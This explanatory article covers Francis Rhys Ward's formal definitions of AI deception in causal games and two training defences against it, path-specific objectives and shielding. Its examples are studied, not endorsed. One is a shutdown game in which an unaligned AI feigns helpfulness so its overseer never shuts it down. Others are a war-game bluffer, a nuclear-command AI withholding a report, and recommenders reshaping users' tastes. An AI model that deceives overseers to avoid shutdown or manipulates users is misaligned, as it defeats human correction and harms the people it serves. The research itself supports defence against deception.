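# Francis Rhys Ward's proposals for mitigating AI deception: path-specific objectives and shielding

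## What counts as deception: Ward's definitions of 2022 and 2023

Francis Rhys Ward is an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on AI deception at Imperial College London. He is now research director of Arrow, a new non-profit in London, according to *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)*, his profile at the research programme MATS. He and various co-authors have proposed two ways to train an AI system so that it does not learn to deceive. Path-specific objectives exclude from the training objective whatever the system would gain by influencing another agent's decision. The second method, shielding, applies to policies, the rules by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. It checks each policy that training produces and rejects any it finds deceptive.

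Both methods need a definition of deception. Ward published "Honesty Is the Best Policy" with Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt at NeurIPS in 2023. The paper defines deception in a formal model of games, gives graphical criteria for it, and reports experiments that mitigate it in reinforcement-learning agents and language models. This account relies on the paper's abstract and on companion papers.

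A system can deceive without anyone having designed it to. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give the example of a negotiation agent that learnt to deceive by playing against itself. But philosophers usually define deception in terms of beliefs and intentions, and whether machines have either is contested. In all of this work, Ward therefore defines the terms by what an agent does and what it would have done had things been different.

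### The war game

The formal setting is the structural causal game, a graph whose variables are chance events, decisions and payoffs. Solid arrows show which variables causally affect which, and dotted arrows show what each agent observes when it decides. Probabilities attached to the graph specify how chance events and payoffs depend on the variables that affect them. The agents' policies determine their decisions, and each agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. Because the arrows are causal, one can ask how play would change if somebody fixed a variable's value or let an agent see something hidden from it.

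*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), an extended abstract for the AAMAS conference, mainly uses a small war game adapted from the signalling literature. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It sees its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees that action, but not the type, and chooses whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

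Suppose the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. The signaller can be honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak, or it can always defend.

| Signaller's type | Signaller's policy | What happens | Signaller gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.9) | Either | Defends, no attack | 3 | 1 |
| Weak (0.1) | Honest | Retreats, attack | 1 | 1 |
| Weak (0.1) | Always defend | Defends, no attack | 2 | 0 |

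The signaller earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 by always defending, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 by being honest. The target's average drops from 1.0 under honesty to 0.9. It still has no reason to change its policy, because if every signaller defends, the action carries no information, and attacking every defender would be right only one time in ten. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. An agent trained to maximise its payoff against this target would learn to bluff.

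### Belief, intention and deception

The 2023 definition starts from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Each part of Carson's definition then needs a behavioural test.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. Philosophers call something close to this acceptance, and Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the relevant notion where agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. Testing what the target believes involves adding an arrow to the graph that lets it see whether "the signaller is strong" is true. With that knowledge, the target would attack a weak signaller and spare a strong one. In the actual game it never attacks,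 so it acts as though it knew the signaller to be strong, and it would have attacked had it known the signaller to be weak. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

An agent *intends* to influence a variable if that influence was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been in place. If the target never attacked, whatever it saw, honesty would earn the signaller 3 every time, while always defending would earn 2.9 on average, because a weak signaller loses a point by defending. The signaller would therefore switch to honesty. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) run the same comparison in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and conclude that the signaller intends the target not to attack.

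A signaller then *deceives* a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

A weak signaller that always defends meets all three conditions for deception. It meets the first because it defends in order to prevent the attack, and the second because the target wrongly believes it is strong. The third requires that the signaller not itself believe "I am strong". It meets this because it defends whether it is strong or weak, and the test for belief requires its action to respond to its type. By the same test it does not believe "I am weak" either, which is odd for an agent that can see its own type, but the third condition does not require that belief. When the signaller is strong, the same policy deceives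 nobody, because the target's belief is true.

The three conditions do not require a false statement, or any statement. Partly for this reason, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt them in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* for a scheme that grades deception research by risk. They evaluate a deceptive game character and find that 95.8% of its successful deceptions used misdirection rather than fabrication, so a check for false statements would have missed nearly all of them. They also use the third condition to distinguish deception from persuasion, because a persuader acts as though the claim it promotes is true.

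### The 2022 definition: deception without intention

A year earlier, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli had tried to define deception without belief or intention. Their 2022 paper defines an *incentive to deceive* as a property of an equilibrium in a game, and builds it up from weaker notions. A signaller has an incentive to influence the target's decision if playing some inferior policy would have led to a different decision, whichever best response the target chose. It has an incentive to signal a fact if this incentive to influence disappears once the target can observe the fact directly. It has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the target acts differently from how it would if it could observe the fact.

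The running example is a shutdown game. An AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's preferences, and only the AI knows which. The AI chooses whether to help, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. The AI gains 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it, but it gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 for a mistake. In equilibrium, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down.

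If the AI helped only when aligned, the human would shut it down half the time, so the AI has an incentive to influence the decision. If the human could see the AI's type, the AI's behaviour would make no difference, so its incentive is to signal its type. A human who saw the type would shut down every unaligned AI, but the actual human shuts down none. Always helping earns the AI an average of 10 points, compared with 1 under the naive policy. The human averages 0 points but would have averaged 1 with the truth. This loss is an instance of a general theorem in the paper, which states that if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision, a truthful policy gives the target the highest payoff it can get.

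The 2022 definition is broad because it leaves out intention. In an example adapted from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault. It earns a point for an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, and nothing for a plain answer, so it gives the coordinates and the human has to guess. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's ignorance. The definition also covers an AI in a nuclear command system that can withhold an intelligence report it has not read. Its goal is to avoid a launch, and it withholds the report because an uninformed human will not launch when an incoming attack is less likely than not.

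Ward and colleagues call this generality both a strength and a weakness. Passing such a broad test gives a high level of assurance, which suits safety-critical uses, but the test does not characterise the agent's behaviour precisely. They note that many philosophers take deceit to be intentional, but leave adding that condition to later work.

### What the 2023 definition excludes

Adding intention to the definition excludes the vault case. The AI's payoff does not depend on the human's guess, so fixing the guess in advance would not change what the AI does, and the first condition fails. The unread report is harder to exclude. In 2022 the authors expected to exclude it by basing the definition on honesty (accurately signalling what one believes) rather than truthfulness (signalling what is true). But the third condition of the 2023 definition requires only that the signaller not believe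 the falsehood, and an AI that has not read the report meets this condition because it has no belief about the report's contents.

The AAMAS abstract gives two examples of what its definition of deception is meant to exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message and the receiver forms a false belief. The sender meant to influence the receiver's course but not to mislead it, so this is not deception. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate believes that a ball was in, says so, and is wrong. The umpire intentionally causes the player to believe something false, but the third condition rules this out as deception because the umpire believes the call.

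The submarine case depends on another clause in the 2023 account of intention, which says that an agent intends the *best possible* outcome of a variable it influences. The sender wants the receiver to avoid the mines, so it does not intend the wrong course. The clause is faulty, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, trace the fault to an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which the 2023 account builds. The 2024 paper's counterexample is a recommender algorithm that earns reward when a user watches, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot make anyone fall asleep, but the clause implies that it intends the viewing of sleeping users and does not intend the viewing it actually causes by serving addictive content.

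The 2024 replacement drops the idea of a best outcome. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends a set of outcomes if some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ would have been at least as good with those outcomes guaranteed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}|W}]$$

The left side is the expected payoff of what the agent did. The right side is the expected payoff of the alternative when, in the circumstances $W$, the variables $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. The definition also requires that no smaller set of guarantees would be enough, which excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended the payout, because he would not have lit the fire if the payout had been guaranteed. He did not intend the damage to the car, because a guarantee that it would burn anyway would not have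 stopped him.

The definition gives the right result in the war game. Always defending is worth 2.9 to the signaller, and honesty with a guarantee against attack is worth 3, so the inequality holds. The guarantee is needed only when the signaller is weak, because the target doesn't attack an honest strong signaller anyway. So when its policy is compared with honesty, the signaller intends only that the target not attack when the signaller is weak.

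### Limits of reading minds from behaviour

Ward and colleagues state two limits of the 2023 definition, one of which is that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends. In the war game, for example, a weak signaller might sincerely but wrongly believe that it is strong, and might have defended whatever its type. Because its action does not respond to its type, the definition's test finds that it does not believe it is strong. The definition therefore classes it as a deceiver, but not the equally mistaken umpire. The problem is worse for language models, since it is less clear what would count as the same agent acting differently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly attributes beliefs to the extent that doing so helps to predict behaviour, but still traces many of the obstacles to testing deception detectors to the attribution of beliefs.

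The other stated limit is that the definition treats belief as all or nothing, when a continuous measure might be more precise. The target in the war game acts as though it were certain that it faces a strong signaller. A sensible target would still be 90% sure, as it was at the start, because a signaller that always defends gives it no new information. Its action is therefore a reasonable bet that sometimes loses. The definition counts this as a false belief and as deception, and cannot distinguish it from the more serious case of a target whose confidence is raised from 10% to 90%.

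Ward has since worked on a third restriction, in the games themselves. The standard diagrams assume that all the agents share correct beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend them to agents with different beliefs. In their example, a human who can see an AI's capabilities is testing whether it reports them truthfully, while the AI thinks that the human cannot see them and will deploy only a weak system. A capable AI then hides its ability but does not deceive the human, who decides not to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI believes it is playing.

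*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, takes its formal definition from signalling theory in the study of animal deception rather than making intention central, as Ward does. It describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. For Ward's purposes, intention has the practical advantage of being tied to the structure of the graph. Ward and colleagues proved in 2024 that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. In the war game, one such chain runs from the signaller's action, through the target's decision, to the signaller's payoff. The AAMAS abstract had already named path-specific objectives, which work on such chains, as the solution to pursue.

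## Path-specific objectives, 2022: training an agent to ignore its influence on a person

Path-specific objectives come from work on recommender systems. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider a system that earns reward when users click on what it shows them. The system can earn more clicks by learning what users like, but also by making their tastes more predictable. Correcting this through the reward function would require somebody to specify which tastes users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the system so that it gains nothing by changing users' tastes in any direction. Everitt later co-wrote "Honesty Is the Best Policy" with Ward. The method also applies to deception, because a deceiver gains by influencing somebody else.

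### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. There may be no ethical way to rank a person's possible views, or people may not trust the designers to do it. In other cases the obstacle is legal, as when a trading system could profit by deliberately moving the price of an asset. Sometimes a designer can specify the right reward but cannot enforce it. If the delicate part is the code that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the code can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.

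Leaving the delicate part out of the reward function does not remove the agent's incentive to influence it. A recommender rewarded only for clicks still gains by changing users' tastes, because tastes affect clicks.

Removing that gain makes an agent safe only if the side effects of its ordinary behaviour are also unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

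### The incentive to control a variable

Removing an incentive requires a test for it. Under an older test, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable to any value it liked. A chess program would therefore have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way of doing so. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) narrowed the test to influence that the agent can exert through its decision. An incentive that meets this narrower test is now called an *instrumental control incentive*.

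Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent makes its decision in two copies. One copy affects the world only through a variable $X$, and the other affects it by every other route. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's payoff, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there must be some situation that can arise, and some alternative action $a$, for which

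$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total payoff and $\mathbf{pa}$ is what it observes when it decides. $X_a$ is the value that $X$ would have taken if the agent had chosen $a$, while everything else still responds to what the agent really did.

If the target in the war game has a fixed policy of attacking only when it sees a retreat, a weak signaller defends, escapes attack and gets 2. If the target instead responded as though the signaller had retreated, it would attack, and the signaller would get 0. Because these payoffs differ, the signaller has an instrumental control incentive on the target's decision.

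The graph alone can rule such incentives out, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) state in *Agent Incentives* that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the payoff. When such a path exists, whether the incentive is actually present depends on the probabilities and payoffs.

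### Cutting the path

A designer usually cannot remove the path from the world, since recommendations will go on affecting tastes. But the designer can remove it from the model that scores the agent's actions during training. The method has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph and divide the state of the world into delicate variables and the rest.
2. Delete the arrows that carry the agent's influence into later delicate variables. These include arrows from the rest of the state as well as from the actions, because influence could otherwise take an indirect route.
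3. Choose a default action and work out what values the delicate variables would take after it.
4. Score each candidate action by the payoff it would bring if the delicate variables took those default values, and train the agent to maximise that score.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting objective is, apart from a constant that does not affect the choice of action,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar{a}}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) \;=\; \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

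The left side is the path-specific objective for a candidate action $a$. $G'$ is the graph after the deletions, $\bar{a}$ is the default action, and $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. $\epsilon$ is one draw of all the chance factors, and the same draw is used for both actions. On the right, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ is the set of values that the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ would have taken after the default action. The right side is therefore the total payoff from taking $a$ and then following $\pi$, with the delicate variables developing as if the agent had taken $\bar{a}$.

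The method keeps the arrows from the delicate variables to the payoff, so a recommender can still take a user's tastes into account and respond if those tastes change for reasons other than its own influence. This distinguishes the method from penalties on side effects, which discourage an agent from changing parts of its environment for any reason.

Farquhar and colleagues call the distribution of default values the "natural distribution". They suggest three ways to estimate it and test each in a simulated recommender.

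| Estimate | Where the values come from | When it is suitable | Version in the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation of some trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system | Recommendations at random |
| State baseline | A rule for how the delicate state develops | The designer knows its usual course | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
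| Fixed state | The delicate state as it stands | Little change is likely | Tastes frozen at the start |

The policy baseline is the most principled choice, and the other two are heuristics. All three remove the incentive, even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the substituted values do not depend on the action being evaluated. If the designer substitutes the values the agent's behaviour would produce, the objective reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

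An earlier version of the idea shows why the choice of default matters. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises Chris Olah's suggestion that an AI should maximise a payoff while ignoring its effect through a channel such as a shutdown button. The button's default distribution comes from the AI's own behaviour, so the objective changes as the behaviour does. In Taylor's example, the AI has four options: make ten paperclips, after which somebody presses the button; destroy the button and make nine; shut down at once; or press the button itself and then shut down. With the button's state held fixed, destroying it only means making one fewer paperclip, so the AI leaves it alone. But no single action is optimal, and the AI has to randomise between shutting down at once and making ten paperclips. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity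 by requiring default values that do not depend on the policy being trained.

### The ice cream and the river

Their first experiment is a toy problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the short path.

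An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path and then takes the short way. A path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and, with a fixed-state estimate, scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. The short way is worth nothing even after a push, so the agent goes the long way.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent evaluates its next action from the new situation and takes the short route. They compared the agents using a corrected payoff that subtracts 11 for a push. This payoff represents what the designer wants but could not write down in a realistic case.

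| Agent | Behaviour | Average payoff | Average corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The low payoff of 1 is intended, because by assumption the original reward leaves out something the designer cares about. The clumsy agent's payoff of 1.43 shows that an agent trained this way can still take advantage of a change in the delicate state that it caused unintentionally.

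### Recommendations that change tastes

The second experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A population of small neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become a little more interested in whatever they see. The networks learn by gradient descent, and every ten steps copies of the best performers replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users more predictable.

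Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They ranked networks for selection by how each would have done with users whose tastes had followed the natural distribution. Across 100 random seeds, all three estimates reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

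The simulated users' tastes still drifted, even though the network had no incentive to change them. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the users grow fonder of anything they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeatedly show a user the same topic.

Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, had the same problem. It moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so no network can benefit for long from the users it has changed. It worked in their simple test environments but not in content recommendation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated it, swapping initially reduced drift by slowing learning, but later it made the networks more accurate, and drift rose.

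### From incentives to deception

Under Ward's definition, a signaller deceives only if it intends to bring about the target's decision. Path-specific objectives matter for deception because this intention requires the same directed path in the graph as an instrumental control incentive. In 2024 Ward and colleagues also proved that any graph with such a path allows some probabilities and payoffs under which the agent does intend the outcome. So a designer who knows only the graph can rule out the intention only by cutting the path.

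For deception, the designer treats the target's decision as the delicate variable. An agent that is optimal for the resulting objective does not intend the target's decision, and so does not deceive, whatever the target believes. In the war game, training with the target's decision fixed at "do not attack" makes honesty the better policy by 0.1, as in the earlier test for intention. Fixing it at "attack" gives the same margin, with honesty averaging 1 and bluffing 0.9. In both cases, a weak signaller that bluffs no longer gains any protection and loses the extra point for retreating.

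However, the signaller's honesty depends on that extra point. Cutting the path removes a motive to deceive but doesn't add a motive to inform, so if a message affected the signaller's payoff only through the target, every message would be equally good for the signaller, true or false.

The proofs also cover only a single decision by a single agent, while deception involves at least two agents. They can be applied to a game if the other agent's policy is assumed to stay fixed, as in the calculation above. Everitt and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when policies adapt to one another. Their example is a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", which learns to predict the reward. The actor's payoff is the critic's score, and no path runs from its action through the state of the world to that score. Yet the actor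 behaves as though it were trying to control the world, because the critic has learnt which actions lead to reward. A signaller and a target that learn together could in principle bypass a cut path in a similar way.

### Influence without intention

Even where the proofs apply, an agent can leave a person with a false belief as a side effect. In the 2022 vault example, the AI's payoff does not depend on the human's guess, so a path-specific objective has no path to remove. Training with one would change neither the AI's unreadable answer nor the human's confusion.

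Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes instrumental control incentives from *impact incentives*, which cover any tendency to influence a variable, including as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also defines influence in a way that can include side effects. Under its definition, a system influences people if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. The random recommender therefore influences people, even though it has no goal.

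The method's safety therefore depends on stability, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove. Finding a harmless-looking behaviour that does damage shows that a system is unstable, but no comparable demonstration exists for stability. They think it is reasonable to assume stability for things that a designer can isolate, such as the code for a reward function, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Even in these cases the assumption can fail, for example if the content that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. Beliefs about a fact that only the signaller can see seem unlikely to be stable, because the target has no other source to correct them.

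In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe how an algorithm can still manipulate people after its designer tries to remove the incentive. A mobile game matches each new player against a stronger opponent, who carries either a longsword or a flashy, expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but a player who loses to the mace overrates it and buys one. To prevent this, the designer has the matching algorithm predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to the mace also learns how to use one. The new ranking and the new skill always occur together in the algorithm's data, so it cannot distinguish their effects on purchases. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it will predict a sale even with the ranking held fixed, and will keep choosing opponents who carry the mace.

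The developers of the incentive concept replied that they had never meant "no incentive" to imply "no influence", and had added the word "instrumental" to make this clear. Their reply answers a complaint about side effects, but the algorithm here, as noted in one of the responses, behaves just as it would if it were manipulating the player on purpose. In a game like the war game, the designer can avoid the problem by cutting the path at the target's decision instead of at a belief. Whatever the target learns can then affect the signaller's score only through a variable that training holds fixed. A conversation with a person has no single point where the designer could cut the path in this way.

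A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives a case where the method does help. A recommender lines up five posts, and a user who declines one leaves the site. Users accept a cat post half the time and a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who reads one panda post will read the rest. Five panda posts average 2 clicks, against about 1 for five cat posts, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent that ignores its effect on opinions expects only about 0.7 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. It may still influence what users think about cats, but it does not choose posts in order to change their opinions.

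### What experiments cannot measure

To compute the objective, the designer needs to know what would have happened to the delicate variables and the payoff, and over several time steps no experiment can reveal this without further assumptions. Suppose today's recommendation affects how long a user stays on the site, and the length of the visit affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes. The path-specific objective keeps the direct effect and removes the effect through tastes. The designer therefore needs to know how many clicks would follow if the visit's actual length affected clicks directly, but the user's tastes were what they would have been after a visit of the default length. An experiment can't measure this because each real visit has only one length. Farquhar and colleagues take the general result from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

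In a simulator, the designer knows the rules and can calculate the answer. Elsewhere, the designer has to make assumptions about how the chance factors behave, or approximate the answer. The graph is also hard to draw when it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, and a person's beliefs are hard to observe. The war game has none of these difficulties because the signaller acts once, everyone can see what the target does, and the signaller's action affects its payoff only directly and through the target's decision.

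## Shielding and the first tests against deception, 2023

A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to influence somebody, whether deceptively or honestly. Sahbane and colleagues looked for a method that would prevent only deception. They adapted shielding, an existing technique for keeping a learning agent safe, and compared it with path-specific objectives in two small games.

### Shields for single actions

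Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors are too harmful to make even once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a *shield* to block such errors during training. In one version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. In the other, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, the shield interferes only when an action could lead to a violation of a written safety rule.

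The designer must supply the rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. A program then treats the problem as a game against the environment and blocks any action after which the environment could force the rule to be broken. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

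Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car and an Atari submarine game. The shielded agents obeyed the safety rules, did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learnt faster.

### Judging a whole policy

A shield of this kind doesn't work well against deception, because whether an action is deceptive depends on the policy behind it. In the war game, defending is honest for a strong signaller, but whether it is honest for a weak one depends on why the signaller defends and what it would have done if it had been strong. Sahbane and colleagues therefore shield the policy as a whole.

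They also apply the shield only during training, to stop the agent from learning a deceptive policy. A shield that overrides an agent's actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may still choose unsafe actions. A policy that has passed the deception check should not need a shield later, provided that the game and the target's behaviour stay the same.

The check takes as input a description of the game, the policies of both agents, a proposition such as "the signaller is strong", and a *reference policy* that the designer knows to be safe. It then goes through every possible *setting*, meaning every combination of values that the chance events can take. In each setting it does the following:

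1. It sets up the game with those values and the two agents' policies.
2. It tests whether the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, using the reference policy as the alternative.
3. It tests whether the target believes the proposition and whether the signaller does.
4. It works out whether the proposition is true.
5. It reports deception if the results meet all three conditions of Ward's definition.

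The check rejects a policy if it finds deception in even one setting. The war game has two settings, strong and weak. Suppose the candidate policy is to always defend and the reference policy is honest. The check finds deception only in the weak setting, and the policy deceives the target in only one game in ten, but the check still rejects it.

Sahbane and colleagues describe the check as sound and complete because it tests every setting. This means it applies the definition without error to the proposition and reference policy it is given. It does not establish that the definition is right or that those two inputs were well chosen.

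### The training loop and its reference policy

The shielding algorithm starts with the reference policy as its current policy. It then repeatedly calculates an "optimal policy" and checks it for deception, using the current policy as the reference. If the "optimal policy" passes, it becomes the current policy.

The pseudocode doesn't make clear where the candidate policies come from. If "optimal" means the policy with the highest payoff, the candidate in the war game would always be the same policy, which is to always defend. The check would reject it each time, and the algorithm would return the policy it started with. The accompanying text describes something more like a search, in which the signaller plays several games with random settings and policies. Whenever it finds a safe policy that outperforms the reference, that policy becomes the new reference.

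On this second reading, the result can depend on the order in which the candidates appear. Suppose the first reference policy in the war game is to always retreat. This policy is safe, but the signaller averages only 0.1 because the target attacks every time. The next candidate is to always defend, which earns 2.9. The test for intention is whether the reference policy would have done as well if the target were certain not to attack. Always retreating would then average 2.1, which is still less than 2.9, so the check would find no intention and accept the bluff. If the honest policy had come up first, it would have become the reference and the check would have rejected the bluff.

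This calculation uses average payoffs to judge intention, as Ward's definition does. The pseudocode does not specify whether the check should instead compare payoffs within each setting. A check that did so would detect the bluff, because a weak signaller gets 2 for defending and would get 3 for retreating without being attacked. With average payoffs, though, the designer needs a starting policy that is good as well as safe.

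### The war game

In the experiments, the target follows a fixed policy of attacking only when it sees a retreat. Without mitigation, the signaller learns to always defend, which deceives the target whenever the signaller is weak. Both path-specific objectives and shielding produce the best honest policy.

Path-specific objectives remove the signaller's incentive to bluff. With the path to the target's decision cut, the signaller can affect only the 1 point it gets for acting according to its type. Under shielding, the signaller still has an incentive to bluff, but the shield rejects the bluffing policy. With either method, honesty lowers the signaller's score by 0.1 points per game.

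### The number-reporting game

Sahbane and colleagues designed their other game so that the signaller can gain only by influencing the target. The signaller sees a random number from 0 to 2, each equally likely, and reports a number to the target, which then bets on what the signaller saw. The target wants to bet correctly, and the signaller usually wants this too. But in 10% of rounds, which only the signaller can recognise, the signaller gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2.

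The paper gives no exact payoffs, so suppose for illustration that the signaller gets 1 for a correct bet and 2 for the wrong bet it prefers in those special rounds. It then earns an average of 1.0 by always reporting the true number, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 by lying in the special rounds. Even when the signaller lies this way, the target does best to believe its reports, because they are right nine times in ten and a blind guess is right one time in three.

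| Training method | War game | Number-reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceives, with the highest payoff | Deceives, with the highest payoff |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | No deception, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The path-specific agent learns nothing because, once training removes the path through the target's bet, every report is worth the same to it. The agent might report numbers at random, and if the target kept trusting it, the target would have a false belief in two rounds out of three. With the illustrative payoffs, the agent would earn 0.4 a round. Sahbane and colleagues correctly record this agent as non-deceptive, since it does not intend any of the target's bets, but the target would be much worse off than with the liar.

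The shield rejects the lying signaller and accepts the honest one. Suppose the number is 0 in a special round and the lying signaller reports 1. The target bets on 1, so it falsely believes that the number is 1. The signaller does not believe this, because it would have reported 2 in a special round if the number were 1. It also intends the bet, because honest reports would earn the same 1.1 if the target were going to make the same bets anyway. An honest signaller also intends the target's bets, but it never causes a false belief, so it passes in all six settings.

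The choice of proposition also matters in this game, because the algorithm checks only one at a time. A signaller that lied only when the number was 1, by reporting 2, would pass a check on "the number is 1", because the target never falsely believes it. To catch every lie in this game, the designer has to run the check on all three numbers.

### The cost of losing honest influence

Sahbane and colleagues point out that a path-specific objective prevents an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with a person, as well as from learning to deceive. For example, a tutoring system might earn reward when students answer questions correctly. If training excluded the system's effect on their answers, the system could not learn which explanations work.

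A designer could partly fix this by adding a small reward for accurate statements, like the extra point in the war game. That requires a way to check during training whether the statements are true. The added reward would also cover only accuracy, and an accurate explanation can still be useless to a student.

Shielding avoids this drawback because it lets the signaller keep any influence that does not deceive, but it needs more information than cutting a path does. The designer can cut a path using the causal graph and some default values for the target's decision, without working out what anyone believes or which propositions are true. Shielding's deception check requires working out both for every setting. Shielding's advantage in the number-reporting game therefore depends on having a model in which beliefs are easy to compute.

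### How strong the evidence is

Sahbane and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts a single step, and the best policies are easy to find without training. The signaller has only four deterministic policies in the war game and 729 in the number-reporting game. The results show that the definition and the two algorithms fit together as intended, but they give little evidence about whether training would find good honest policies in a game too large to solve by hand.

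The fixed target is another simplification. Sahbane and colleagues justify it by choosing games in which the signaller can rarely gain from deception, so the target does best to keep trusting it. If most signallers in the war game were weak, a sensible target would stop trusting one that always defends. The experiments do not include targets that become suspicious or signallers that adapt to suspicion.

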